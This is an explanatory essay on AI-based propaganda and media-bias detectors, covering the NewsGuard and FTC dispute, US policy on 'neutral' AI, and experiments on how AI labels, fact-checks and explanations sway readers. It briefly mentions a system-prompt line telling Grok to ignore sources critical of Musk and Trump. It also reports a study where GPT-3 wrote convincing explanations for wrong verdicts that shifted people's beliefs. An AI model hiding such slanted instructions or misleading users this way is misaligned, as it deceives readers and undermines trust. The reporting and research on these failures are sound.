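Brendan Carr, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), accused NewsGuard of censorship. NewsGuard (2024) replied with a list of conservative outlets that it rated as credible, including Fox News, the *New York Post* and *National Review*. It added in its petition that it scores Fox News higher than the liberal channel MSNBC, and the conservative *Daily Caller* higher than the liberal *Daily Kos*.

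These examples make a blanket rule against conservatives very unlikely, but NewsGuard could still have a smaller slant, such as checking Newsmax's claims more closely than those of an equally careless site on the left. The lower average for right-leaning outlets doesn't prove a slant, for the same reason that unequal flags didn't prove one in the example of the two camps. To find out, someone would have to check how often NewsGuard wrongly fails outlets on each side, using judges whom both sides accept.

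The left has complained as well. Consortium News, a left-leaning site, sued over its low rating, alleging that NewsGuard was acting for the US government. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2025. According to NewsGuard, she found that the site hadn't adequately alleged government control and that the disputed statements were opinions. The ruling doesn't show that the rating was fair, because a legally protected opinion can still be biased.

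### How the charge of bias became a weapon

Republicans in Congress acted on the complaints first. AllSides' *Musk-backed conspiracy theory made it into the new defense bill* (2023) describes an amendment that appeared to bar the Pentagon from using NewsGuard or similar companies to decide where to place recruitment adverts.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American competition law. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then one of its commissioners, wrote that NewsGuard had helped lead advertising boycotts that censored conservative and independent media, and that this may have broken that law. Donald Trump chose him as FTC chairman the next month. In May 2025 the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. Its 31 requests covered NewsGuard's methods, its customers and all documents relating to its ratings.

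NewsGuard handed over more than 40,000 pages. In January 2026, it petitioned the FTC to cancel the demand, arguing that the demand was retaliation for protected speech. It said its legal costs had exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation.

Ferguson himself wrote the decision on NewsGuard's petition, although one of the issues was whether his own statements showed a retaliatory motive. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, he answered that NewsGuard was one of many recipients, with 17 demands still outstanding in the same investigation. He wrote that every demand costs money to answer and that NewsGuard hadn't shown that it had changed anything it published. He described his earlier statements as ordinary remarks about enforcement priorities.

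The investigation has a real competition argument behind it. If rival advertising agencies agree to use the same blacklist, an outlet on the list can't go to another agency, and advertisers can't choose an agency with a different standard. This would be a problem even if the list were fair. But a company that publishes ratings isn't necessarily part of such an agreement, and the investigation could be motivated by both antitrust concerns and a wish to punish critics.

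NewsGuard sued in February 2026. Courts have reacted differently to the FTC's demands:

- In August 2025 a judge blocked a similar demand to Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media. The judge called it "a straightforward First Amendment violation", as Media Matters (2025) reported, and an appeals court kept the block in place that October.
- In NewsGuard's case, Judge Dabney Friedrich refused a preliminary injunction in April 2026. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, NewsGuard's lawyer said this was because it hadn't shown irreparable harm. That isn't a ruling that the FTC acted lawfully.

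NewsGuard appealed, and three judges heard the case on 6 October 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that they asked what harm the company had suffered. The judges don't appear to have ruled by early December.

### What the advertising agencies agreed to

The FTC had withdrawn its demand shortly before Judge Friedrich's decision because it had found another way to deal with NewsGuard's ratings. In 2025 it approved a merger between two large advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, with conditions. Under the final order, Omnicom can't deny advertising to publishers because of their political viewpoint unless an individual client tells it to (FTC, 2025).

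Newsmax had objected that an earlier version of the order wouldn't cover NewsGuard. The FTC then expanded the order's definition of "political or ideological viewpoints" to include views on "the veracity of news reporting", and added a reference to adherence to journalistic standards. Ferguson denies that this was retaliation. He points out that the order doesn't name NewsGuard, that other commenters had raised similar concerns, and that the order came after the demand and so can't have caused it.

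In April 2026 the FTC and eight states accused three more agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of colluding since 2018 on a common standard for "misinformation". The FTC alleges that NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, a British non-profit that rates news sites, used this standard to cut off money from disfavoured political views. The agencies settled the same day, so no court has tested the allegation at trial. A sixth agency, Havas, later accepted a similar order.

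The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to Dentsu US, Inc* (2026) bars Dentsu for ten years from making agreements with competing agencies to restrict business with news publishers. Dentsu also can't rely on its own list of outlets to avoid if the list is based on political viewpoints, accuracy judgements or another organisation's journalistic standards. An advertiser can still ask for such a list, but Dentsu can't offer that list to other clients. Dentsu, which admitted no wrongdoing, must also report how often publishers appear on clients' lists because of political ideology.

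The ban on agreements with competitors is a conventional remedy for collusion, but the ban on Dentsu's own lists is harder to justify that way, because an agency that decides alone isn't colluding with anyone. Elise Phillips of Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for open communications, made a similar objection to the Omnicom order. In MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions* (2025), she says the order involves the government in deciding which outlets should get advertising money.

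The FTC's explanation to the court in April is also hard to reconcile with Ferguson's argument in March that nobody was singling out NewsGuard. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports that the FTC wrote that the settlements had "resolved the issues related to NewsGuard" behind the demand. The conditions may still have had a proper antitrust purpose, but limiting the use of NewsGuard's ratings was evidently one of the FTC's aims.

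This dispute follows the same steps as the invented case of the opposition newspaper. The FTC controlled a definition under which a judgement about accuracy counts as a political viewpoint. It applied the definition to companies that rate news, and the largest advertising agencies had to act on it. NewsGuard may or may not be biased, but it lost money and customers because of the accusation before anyone had proved it.

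### The researchers who built automated tools

Some of the accusations concern software much closer to a propaganda detector. In February 2024 the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published a staff report called *The Weaponization of the National Science Foundation*. The foundation, which funds much of American academic research, had put $39 million into a programme on trust in online communication. The committee concluded that the programme was paying for AI tools to censor speech "at scale".

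Its best evidence came from a University of Michigan team's pitch for WiseDex, a tool to help platforms find posts that broke their misinformation rules. In the speaker's notes, the team offered platforms a way of "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". This describes the arbiter role quite openly, since a platform could have let someone else's software make a decision it didn't want to defend.

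The foundation replied that it does not engage in censorship and has no role in platforms' content policies. The research teams had described their tools as help for journalists, fact-checkers and platform staff, who would still decide what to do with a flagged post. That distinction is fair in principle, but staff with thousands of flags to review may simply accept them. However, a sales pitch for a prototype doesn't show that any platform removed a post because of the tool.

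After Trump returned to office, the committee's view became policy. In April 2025 the foundation began cancelling grants, scores of them for research on misinformation. It said it would no longer support work against misinformation if that work "could be used to infringe" Americans' speech rights. Somebody could use almost any study of misinformation that way, so the rule gives officials wide discretion. It also threatens research that critics of detectors ought to want, such as studies of whether the software treats both parties alike.

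In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. They included Clare Melford, who runs the Global Disinformation Index, and Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Ahmed was already living legally in the United States, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

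Melford's organisation had given its critics good grounds for complaint. In 2022 it published a list of the ten American news sites it rated as having the highest risk of disinformation. All ten were conservative or libertarian, including *Reason*, a libertarian magazine with a long record of conventional journalism. This gives advertisers good reason to distrust the list, but a government that bars the person behind it is punishing a published opinion.

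Private lawsuits against researchers can have a similar effect. Masnick (2026), in *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed*, argues that one lawsuit had already succeeded in censoring people by the time a court dismissed it, about three years after it began. Masnick is a fierce critic of these lawsuits, but researchers do have to pay for lawyers whether or not they win.

### Can a government require neutral AI?

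In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It applies to language models that federal agencies buy, so it would presumably cover a propaganda detector built on one. The models must be "truth-seeking", which means accurate and open about uncertainty, and "ideologically neutral". Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

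In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office required agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and get basic documentation from vendors, such as a description of the model, rules for acceptable use and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, including a model's instructions and the results of bias tests. Under the order, a vendor that loses its contract for breaking the rules may have to pay for removing its model.

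The case for these rules is that a government shouldn't buy software with hidden political bias, and that disclosure makes such bias easier to find. An agency that could read a detector's instructions would notice a line like the one telling Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. The order also leaves companies free to sell what they like to other customers, and says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market.

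The case against the order starts with its examples. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as a "destructive" ideology, and lists critical race theory, "transgenderism" and systemic racism among the concepts that can distort a model's answers. It lists no comparable concepts from the right. A developer who wants a contract therefore knows which mistakes officials are likely to look for. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the policy a "civil liberties nightmare". Companies would probably rather sell one model than maintain a separate one for the government, so the order could also affect the models the public uses.

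"Ideologically neutral" also needs a test, but the order doesn't include one. Officials could approve the detector from the two-camp example because its error rates are equal, or reject it because it flags the two camps at different rates, so whoever picks the test has a good deal of control over the result.

Even a strictly neutral model could cite state propaganda simply because it is available. Siskind points out in *The quiet way AI normalizes foreign influence* that many credible news organisations block AI tools from their sites, while authoritarian states make their material easy for those tools to find. Disclosing how the model cites sources would reveal this problem, but wouldn't make better sources available.

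### Motive and effect

Motive is clearest where the people in charge wrote it down. The Chinese instructions specify political content, and Ferguson announced whom he wanted to investigate before he had the power to do it. His antitrust concern may still be sincere, and the only judge to find retaliation did so in the parallel Media Matters case. There is no comparable evidence that NewsGuard set out to punish conservatives, and the EU's mistake can probably be explained without a political motive.

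The effects are less well documented than the accusations. NPR could measure what it lost, and NewsGuard has given figures for its legal costs. But the FTC's settlement announcements don't show how much advertising any conservative outlet lost because of a rating, or how much of that loss came from collusion rather than advertisers' own choices. Newsmax might have lost some of the same advertisers without NewsGuard.

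None of these cases shows the whole sequence with a detector that marks propaganda techniques. The Chinese dataset involved a language model but has no known victims, while the NewsGuard ratings that affected advertising came from people. A government or company could use existing technology to make advertising depend on a language model's labels. If it kept the definitions secret, the affected outlets might never learn why their income fell.

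## Why do readers object to an AI that decides what is propaganda?

Readers can object to a propaganda detector even if no government or advertiser misuses it. Some doubt that software can judge a contested subject, and others want to know the politics of the people who built it. But researchers who asked 150 ordinary news readers about a similar tool found more trust than objection. The experts they interviewed were more sceptical.

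### What people told the toolmakers

After testing GPT-4 as a propaganda detector in 2023, the Zurich group built ClarifAI, which finds propaganda in news articles and explains it to the reader. Zavolokina, Sprenkamp and colleagues (*Think Fast, Think Slow, Think Critical*, 2024) designed it to nudge readers from what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes as quick, automatic thinking towards slow, analytical thinking. In an online experiment they found that it encouraged more critical reading, and they stress the value of the explanations. *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (Hoferer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports the same immediate effect with a newer tool, but the effect vanished once people had to read without help.

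The University of Zurich's project page for *ClarifAI* describes it as a tool that spots propaganda and helps you understand "why it is misleading". This assumes that all propaganda misleads. The measles appeal in the invented example was true, so its writer could fairly object to having it called misleading.

*Media Bias Detector* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Pennsylvania tool that charts the coverage of ten large publishers, from Breitbart to the Guardian. OpenAI's GPT-4o labels each article's topic and tone, and whether it leans towards Democrats or Republicans. Anyone who relies on these labels is accepting an AI model's political judgement of the news, though the tool doesn't look for propaganda.

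The researchers interviewed 13 experts, of whom six worked in journalism, five in communications research and two in political science. Each expert chose two publishers and spent ten minutes using any existing tool to compare the publishers' bias, then ten minutes doing the same with the Media Bias Detector.

Several experts doubted that a language model could handle nuance, especially on subjects like child tax credits or international conflicts. One was comfortable with AI classifying formulaic stories such as financial reports, but wanted more evidence that it could classify subjective ones. Another immediately asked whether people were checking the labels. A political scientist wanted to see articles that the model had labelled "Strong Democrat" or "Strong Republican". A communications researcher asked for the full text of articles on climate change, because a story can be hopeful in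 one paragraph and bleak in the next, and the model might label it neutral.

Others accepted AI as the practical way to cover so much news. The head of a journalism consulting company took this view but kept comparing the tool's ratings with what they already knew about the publishers.

Wang and colleagues concluded that the experts' trust depended on whether they could see, interpret and agree with the model's decisions. Publishing the reasons for a verdict helps readers see and interpret it, but can also show them exactly where they disagree. Their trust may then fall, as it should if the verdict is wrong.

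Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common these doubts are, so the team also surveyed 150 news consumers, balanced between Democrats, Republicans and independents. After trying the tool, 76 trusted its labels "mostly" and 52 "somewhat". Learning that an AI model had produced the labels did not change trust on average. Trust rose when the researchers said that humans monitored samples of the model's work.

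That reassurance may be weaker than it sounds. According to Annenberg School's *AI-Powered Bias Detector Transforms News Analysis*, research assistants read some of the articles every week to verify the labels, but they see the model's answer first and judge whether it is reasonable instead of labelling the article themselves. Wang and colleagues chose this method because reasonable people often disagree about an article's lean. That disagreement also means that a slightly slanted label may look reasonable on its own, so the method will catch blunders more reliably than a slight but consistent slant.

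The survey probably also understates how much people would object to a propaganda detector. Its participants spent a few minutes looking at charts about publishers, and none of them saw a sentence they believed marked in red. Even so, one of their most frequent requests was to know the political leanings of the team that built the tool.

### Nobody appointed it

One objection is that the developer of a propaganda detector appoints itself to judge the news. Voters can't remove it as they can a politician, and an outlet that disputes a result may not be able to appeal as it could against a judge's ruling.

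The best reply is that nobody elects film critics or newspaper editors either. Anyone may publish an opinion about an article, and a developer's opinion has only the authority that other people give it. Many developers say they don't want to be arbiters. Afroz and colleagues write that systems like theirs must not decide what is true, legitimate or politically valid. Duncan Watts, who leads the Pennsylvania team, says he wants to hold up a "data-driven mirror" to journalism. *An online tool to unmask propaganda on social media*, from the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, describes a project whose goal is "not to censor or decide for people".

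These disclaimers are probably sincere, but the Chilean tool still decides what counts as propaganda when it marks a passage and names the technique from a list of twenty, even if the reader is free to reject that decision. The mirror comparison also understates the role of human judgment, because somebody chose the ten publishers, the list of topics and a scale that runs from Democrat to Republican.

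A developer can't control how much authority readers give the tool. The Pennsylvania team designed theirs to help people judge for themselves, yet 128 of the 150 participants trusted its labels at least somewhat. The defence that a tool helps readers judge for themselves works well for a browser extension that they install and can switch off. It fails when a platform or advertising agency acts on the labels, because the outlet and its readers never agreed to that.

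### It may have politics of its own

Wang and colleagues found that their own tool, which used GPT-4o, tended to associate some topics with a party, whatever the article argued. It treated climate change and women's healthcare as Democratic subjects, and immigration and crime as Republican ones. It might therefore rate an editorial against a carbon tax as more Democratic than it is. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o, but a newer model could have the same fault.

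They reply that comparisons can be informative even if the individual labels are wrong. Suppose two newspapers cover the carbon tax, and fair scores would be 0 for the first and 1 for the second, where higher means more Republican. If the model scores every climate article one point too Democratic, the newspapers get −1 and 0. Both scores are wrong, but the reader can still see that the second newspaper is one point more Republican than the first.

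This only works if the model makes the same error with both newspapers. It may not, since Germani and Spitale found that a model's judgement of a statement can change with the supposed author's nationality, and an outlet's name could have a similar effect. The reply also doesn't help much when a detector highlights a single sentence, because the reader has nothing to compare it with.

One survey participant wanted people of all political preferences to build the tool together, and another wanted independent organisations to audit it regularly. An audit would probably help more than publishing the team's politics, because even a team of Republicans using GPT-4o would have had a model that treated climate change as a Democratic subject. In *Biased by design* (2025), Zavolokina's group considered using the bias instead of hiding it.

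### It can't see what an article leaves out

If a news report on a new dam leaves out the villagers who were expelled, software that reads only that report can't detect the omission. A better language model couldn't either, unless it had another source.

The best reply is to compare outlets. The Media Bias Detector groups articles about the same event, so users can see which facts each publisher included. It also measures how much attention each event gets. On 21 August 2024, the tool showed 33 articles about the Democratic National Convention and seven about negotiations for a ceasefire in Gaza. One of the political scientists thought this showed that the convention was distracting Americans from something important. The counts can't show whether that is right, but they do show an imbalance that nobody could have found by reading one article.

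A comparison can reveal an omission only if somebody has published the missing fact. If three foreign newspapers mention the villagers, a tool that includes those newspapers can show that the state news agency didn't. If the government keeps every journalist out of the valley, all the reports will look equally complete. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method has a similar limitation, because its list of topics comes from what is already in the news. Their ten publishers also include no local outlets, which might be the first to report on a village.

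### It does the reader's thinking

The Pennsylvania survey gives a good example of how quickly people adopt a tool's verdict. The researchers asked 150 participants how the *Wall Street Journal* had covered the American economy in 2024. At first, 38 said they didn't know the newspaper, and the rest were split almost evenly between calling the coverage pro-Democrat, pro-Republican and neutral. After using the tool, 101 called it neutral.

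Wang and colleagues call this the correct answer. But GPT-4o had labelled most of the articles neutral, and the charts didn't link to the articles, so the participants had learned how the model rated the *Journal*. The rating may well be right, and it is reasonable to rely on software to summarise hundreds of articles you will never read, but that is a different skill from judging an article.

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) also warns that readers may use labels to filter out articles whose perspective differs from their own. It favours discussing the bias in a text over giving it an explicit label.

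The best reply is that people can learn from labels to detect bias without them. Spinde, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Media Literacy*, trained people on articles with bias labels and then gave them unlabelled news on new topics, where they detected more bias than a control group. The improvement was 0.42 standard deviations with labels made by people and 0.23 with labels made by AI, both fairly small.

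So a label needn't stop people thinking, although readers apparently learned more from the human labels. But such a test counts readers as detecting bias correctly when they agree with the researchers' standard. If the labels had a political slant, readers could learn that slant from the same training.

### It concentrates power over journalism

In a post about a service that judges bias in news and guides buyers, Ben Werdmuller, who writes about media and the internet, calls such services "single points of failure with outsize power over the journalism industry". He thinks no single entity should decide what counts as bias or where buyers should spend their money, and asks who will watch that entity's own "inevitable bias". He adds that anyone who offers AI as a bias-free solution has "already lost".

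One objection is to relying on a single judge, and it would apply even if that judge were usually right. If 500 editors each misjudge a different newspaper, no newspaper suffers much, but one mistake in a list of propaganda outlets that 500 advertisers buy can cost a newspaper most of its income.

The obvious reply is to have competing detectors. They are cheap to build now that a language model can do most of the analysis. DIZH, a funding programme of Zurich's universities, paid 74,900 Swiss francs over 12 months for the Zurich group's browser extension, according to its project page, *Apollolytics*. At that price, a newspaper association, a trade union and a church could each have a detector, and readers could compare them.

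Competition protects outlets only if the detectors can make different mistakes, but many of them share components. Both the Media Bias Detector and the extension that Hoferer and colleagues tested run on GPT-4o. When the extension looks up background information for the reader, it excludes every website that Media Bias/Fact Check classes as "questionable". Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings also supplied the labels for QProp and helped determine which articles were included in the Propaganda Techniques Corpus. An outlet that Media Bias/Fact Check misjudges could therefore count as propaganda in one detector's training data and be missing from the background information in another, and a reader who consulted both would think two independent tools agreed.

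### The *Los Angeles Times* and its "Insights"

In March 2025 the *Los Angeles Times* began adding a feature called "Insights" to opinion pieces, which used AI to label each piece's political lean, summarise its argument and set out opposing views. In a letter to readers, the paper's owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, said a wider range of viewpoints would support its journalism and help readers navigate the issues facing the country.

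The feature almost immediately drew criticism over a column about the Ku Klux Klan in 1920s Anaheim. The opposing views included a passage that critics read as playing down the Klan's racism, and the newspaper removed the Insights from that column. The union representing its journalists objected that editorial staff had not vetted the AI's analysis, and doubted that it would increase trust in the media.

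Soon-Shiong's aim addresses part of the objection about omissions, because opposing views can supply what a columnist leaves out. But software that has to find another side for every column will also look for one when the subject is the Klan. An editor would probably have caught this before publication, and human checking raised trust in the Pennsylvania survey.

### Would milder wording help?

Much of what technique detectors flag is emotive wording. A sceptical reader might say that she distrusts an article because of its claims, not its wording. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) tested something close to this.

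The study used ten opinion headlines from the liberal broadcaster MSNBC, each with a one-line description. Conservatives had trusted these ten the least out of 20. OpenAI's language model o3-mini replaced the emotive words with milder ones without changing the argument. For example, in the headline "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate", "attack" became "criticism" and "license" became "permission".

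The researchers showed each of 176 Republicans all ten headlines, choosing at random between the original and the milder version. On average, the milder versions were rated 0.09 points less biased against conservatives on a scale from 0 to 6, a difference that could easily be chance. Trust in the headlines and willingness to consider their perspective didn't change significantly either.

When another 100 conservatives saw both versions side by side, they noticed the difference, rating the originals 63 out of 100 for bias and the milder versions 59. But newspaper readers normally see only one version.

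The language model predicted a much larger effect. When the researchers had it simulate 176 Republicans with the same characteristics as the real ones, the milder wording lowered its bias ratings by 0.44. Five other models also wrongly predicted that this wording would lower the ratings. A developer who tests a detector on simulated readers could therefore badly overestimate how much real readers care about emotive words.

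The best reply to the sceptical reader comes from a second experiment, in which the model could this time rephrase whole headlines in a "conservative communication style". The headline about the Civil Rights Act now said that people viewed Trump's "recent stance" as permitting discrimination. Among 176 conservatives, bias ratings fell by 0.34 and trust rose by 0.37 on a seven-point scale. The 172 liberals also trusted the new versions slightly more, and didn't find them more biased against liberals.

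The text does matter, though perhaps more for how it makes a claim than for its individual words. The deeper rewrite turned an accusation into a report of other people's opinion, which is arguably a different claim. Conservative raters who compared the pairs of headlines said the deeper rewrite had changed the factual claims in 38% of cases, compared with 24% for the simple word swaps. Some of the extra trust may have come from weakening the criticism.

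This is a problem for a detector that mainly flags loaded language. It would flag "attack" and probably pass "criticism", but the conservatives in the first experiment found the two versions about equally biased. An outlet that removed every flagged word might therefore not win over any of its opponents, though the detector could still help someone who wants to notice emotive wording.

### Both sides can see the same coverage as hostile

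In a study published in 1985, the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed Stanford students television reports about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two Beirut refugee camps. A Lebanese militia carried out the massacre while Israeli forces controlled the area. Pro-Israeli students thought the reports were biased against Israel, and pro-Arab students thought the same reports were biased in Israel's favour.

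Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. Feroz and Kunst define it as partisans' tendency to see neutral or balanced coverage as biased against their own position, and describe it as robust across topics, types of media and countries. In their second experiment, rewriting the headlines reduced perceived bias, which suggests that the hostile media effect doesn't fully explain it.

People also see bias more readily in what others read. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* cites a 2020 Gallup survey in which 69% of respondents were concerned about bias in other people's news, but only 29% about bias in their own. They disagreed on its direction, with 22% seeing it as left-wing and 18% as right-wing. The paper also describes a social media trend in which people list the "propaganda" they don't fall for. Some list birth control and others list opposition to it, so no verdict on an article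 about contraception could satisfy both groups.

People already see news through their politics, so they will probably see a propaganda detector's flags the same way. Suppose a detector flags 20 articles from each of two camps, and all 40 flags are correct. Readers in each camp accept 18 of the flags on their opponents' articles but only eight of those on their own side's. By their count, the detector has wrongly flagged their own side 12 times and the other side twice. Both camps conclude that it is heavily biased against them, although it flagged the same number of articles from each and made no mistakes.

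Developers still can't use the hostile media effect to dismiss a particular complaint, because partisans would complain about a slanted detector too. Complaints from both sides are also poor evidence of fairness, since even a detector that was clearly harder on one camp would probably draw complaints from both.

Someone has to read the flagged passage to tell whether a complaint is justified. For example, a loyal reader of Freedom Outpost would have been right to object when a model flagged the site's notice about free updates as propaganda.

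## How much do AI labels change readers' judgement?

The harm a slanted detector does depends on how many readers believe its flags. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 50 of camp A's articles in a month and 10 of camp B's, and 1,000 people read each of them with the tool switched on. If one reader in eight believes a wrong flag, camp A's articles get 6,250 unfair readings and camp B's get 1,250, a difference of 5,000. If only one in a hundred does, they get 500 and 100, a difference of 400, even though the detector is equally slanted.

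Few experiments have measured how much AI propaganda labels change readers' judgement. In most experiments on AI labels, the model judged something similar, such as whether a headline was true or whether an article leaned left.

### Reading with a detector, then without it

Hoferer and colleagues ran the closest test in 2025, on their browser extension. They recruited 506 native English speakers with no background in media or politics and split them into five groups of about 100. The control group read an article without help. The second group read an overview of the 14 propaganda techniques first. The other three groups read a different article with the extension, which highlighted passages that GPT-4o had flagged. One of these groups also saw explanations of the flags, one saw background information from the web, and one saw both. All three then read the control group's article without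 the extension. A week later, 424 participants returned and read another article, again without help.

After each article, participants answered six questions about how they had been thinking, such as whether they had skimmed or read slowly, and whether they had stuck to their first impressions or kept updating them. The researchers counted slower, more deliberate reading as critical thinking. As in the original ClarifAI experiment, people using the extension scored higher than the control group. The difference was clearest for those who saw both explanations and background.

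The improvement disappeared as soon as readers no longer had the extension. On the next article, the five groups' scores didn't differ significantly. A week later, only one comparison between groups showed a significant difference, which could easily be due to chance. The overview of techniques had no measurable effect either.

Even the improvement during use is less certain than it looks. Extension users and the control group read different articles, which were about equally hard to read but may not have been equally provocative. People who have to look through highlights and explanations will also tend to report reading slowly, which doesn't necessarily mean they judge the article better. Hoferer and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on self-reports and that the extension made people spend more effort on the article.

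Participants who had used the extension said it made them more aware of propaganda techniques, but they were no better than the others at identifying propagandistic passages. This test was also flawed, because the passages it counted as propaganda were ones the extension had flagged, so a participant who rejected a false positive would have lost a mark.

The background information wasn't neutral either. The extension filtered its sources by Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, and it instructed the model to put "potentially misleading statements" in context, whatever the reader had selected. The experiment didn't test whether this changed anyone's political views.

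If people learn so little from one session with a detector, they probably don't absorb much of its slant either. But the researchers think participants used the extension as a "crutch", and people who depend on a tool will keep using it. They would then be exposed to its slant in every article they read.

### What readers learn from labels

The experiments by Spinde and colleagues are more encouraging about whether readers can learn to spot bias. In the first, 470 people in the United States and Britain rated 23 sentences for bias. One group saw highlights on the sentences that media experts had labelled as biased, another saw highlights chosen by a classifier, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated 23 new sentences without highlights. Each person's score measured how well their ratings agreed with the experts' labels.

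The researchers report the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. The d was 0.42 for the experts' labels and 0.23 for the classifier's. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the expert-label group did better than about 66% of the control group, and the average person in the classifier-label group did better than about 59%. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

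But these figures combine both halves of the experiment, and the highlights were visible in one of them. On the unlabelled sentences alone, d was 0.25 for the experts' labels and 0.21 for the classifier's, and the second result could be chance. The two groups that had seen labels did almost equally well on these sentences, so there is little evidence that people learn more from experts' labels than from a classifier's. The classifier dated from 2021 and matched the experts only moderately well, with an F1 of 73. People may therefore learn something even from labels that are often wrong, though the control group also improved, presumably through practice.

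It isn't clear why the Zurich group's participants lost their improvement while these participants kept some of theirs. They practised on 23 sentences instead of one article, and the researchers tested them within minutes. The two teams also measured different things.

The second experiment, with 846 Americans, compared different kinds of label. Highlighting biased phrases worked best. Some participants also saw politicised labels, which underlined phrases typical of left-wing or right-wing outlets and showed which side used them. These participants were later less accurate at finding biased sentences in an unlabelled article about the launch of the James Webb telescope, but the effect was very small, accounting for about half a percent of the variation in scores. Spinde and colleagues suggest that the labels may have reminded readers of their own political identity.

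However, the politicised labels did help while they were visible. Participants had to say which of two articles about the trial of Kyle Rittenhouse, an American teenager who shot three people during a protest, contained more biased wording. With the labels, 71% chose correctly, compared with 63% without them. The labels tended to make people less accurate only when the articles went against their own politics and no biased sentences were highlighted.

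A developer could reasonably conclude that naming the technique in a passage is safer than naming the political side that uses it. More conservative participants also scored lower in general. They may have been worse at spotting bias, or they may have disagreed with the experts about what bias is, and the experiment can't show which.

### When the verdict is wrong

Labels that are mostly right can still do harm when they are wrong. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 40 real political headlines to a representative sample of 2,159 Americans. The headlines were split evenly between true and false, and between those favouring each party. Some participants saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5 under every headline, some could choose whether to see it, some saw fact-checks written by people, and a control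 group saw none.

ChatGPT was good at spotting false headlines and poor at confirming true ones:

| ChatGPT's verdict | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't improve it, whether people had to see them or could choose whether to. The human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points, mostly because people believed more of the true headlines. A simple explanation for the difference is that ChatGPT confirmed only three true headlines. The result doesn't show that readers prefer human judgement, since these participants weren't told who had written the fact-checks.

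The average also combines opposite effects. When ChatGPT wrongly labelled a true headline false, belief in it fell by nearly 13 percentage points. When its verdict on a false headline was "unsure", belief rose by 9 points, apparently because some readers took the verdict as mild support. A propaganda detector could have the same effect by highlighting a passage in yellow or leaving it unmarked. If it flagged nothing in the state news agency's report on the dam, some readers might trust the report more than they would have without the tool.

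False flags may also do more damage because many readers are already suspicious. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a review and meta-analysis, found that people's judgements of news were biased towards scepticism, especially when headlines came with pictures. *Echoes of Doubt* cites earlier research which found that warning people about deception can lead them to reject true information, even if it also helps them spot false information. A detector constantly warns readers about deception, so it could make them distrust the press in general, including articles it never flags.

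DeVerna told PsyPost that the version of ChatGPT in the study was already outdated. Current models with web access would almost certainly confirm more true headlines and so mislead fewer readers overall, but the study gives no reason to think that readers would be better at resisting the remaining mistakes. Readers may even check less if the tool is usually right.

### Why explanations can make things worse

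Developers usually add explanations so that readers can judge a flag for themselves. This works only if a bad explanation makes readers doubt the flag. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested this on news headlines with 589 Americans. Participants rated each headline from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw a verdict from an AI system, and could then change their rating. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. To get reasons for wrong verdicts, the researchers had the model complete sentences such as "This is false because…" about headlines that were true.

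A wrong verdict without a reason lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points, and adding a reason lowered it by a further 0.72. For false headlines, a wrong verdict alone raised belief by 0.71 points, and adding a reason raised it by another 0.32. The reasons given for wrong verdicts also changed people's ratings more than honest explanations did.

People who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were not significantly better protected. People who trusted AI were more likely to follow a verdict given without an explanation, but adding an explanation had about the same extra effect whether or not they trusted AI. Explanations were somewhat less convincing when their conclusions didn't follow from the reasons given.

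These effects are probably larger than they would be for someone reading the news. The researchers picked good explanations from several generated for each headline, and they asked people whether they wanted to revise their ratings, which encourages revision. But the set-up resembles Propasafe-Hybrid, whose language model explains verdicts it can't change. If the system wrongly flags a harmless sentence and the model names a plausible propaganda technique, the reader gets a convincing explanation for a false positive.

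A language model's explanation can mislead even if nobody asks the model to defend a wrong answer. In *Plausibility Machines* (2026), Wessel, Hinterreiter and colleagues had 504 American adults read a news article and rate how biased it was. Participants then read an explanation of its bias by either an expert or a language model, without learning which, and rated the article again. A control group got no explanation. Only the language model's explanations significantly increased how much bias people saw.

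The model's explanations brought readers closer to the experts' ratings for clearly biased articles, but led them to see bias that the experts didn't in articles with little or none. The researchers describe this as a pattern in the averages, so it is less certain than the main result. They attribute it to the instructions, because a model asked to identify bias will identify some however little there is. Language models also tend to flag too much text as propaganda, and this experiment suggests that many readers would accept those judgements.

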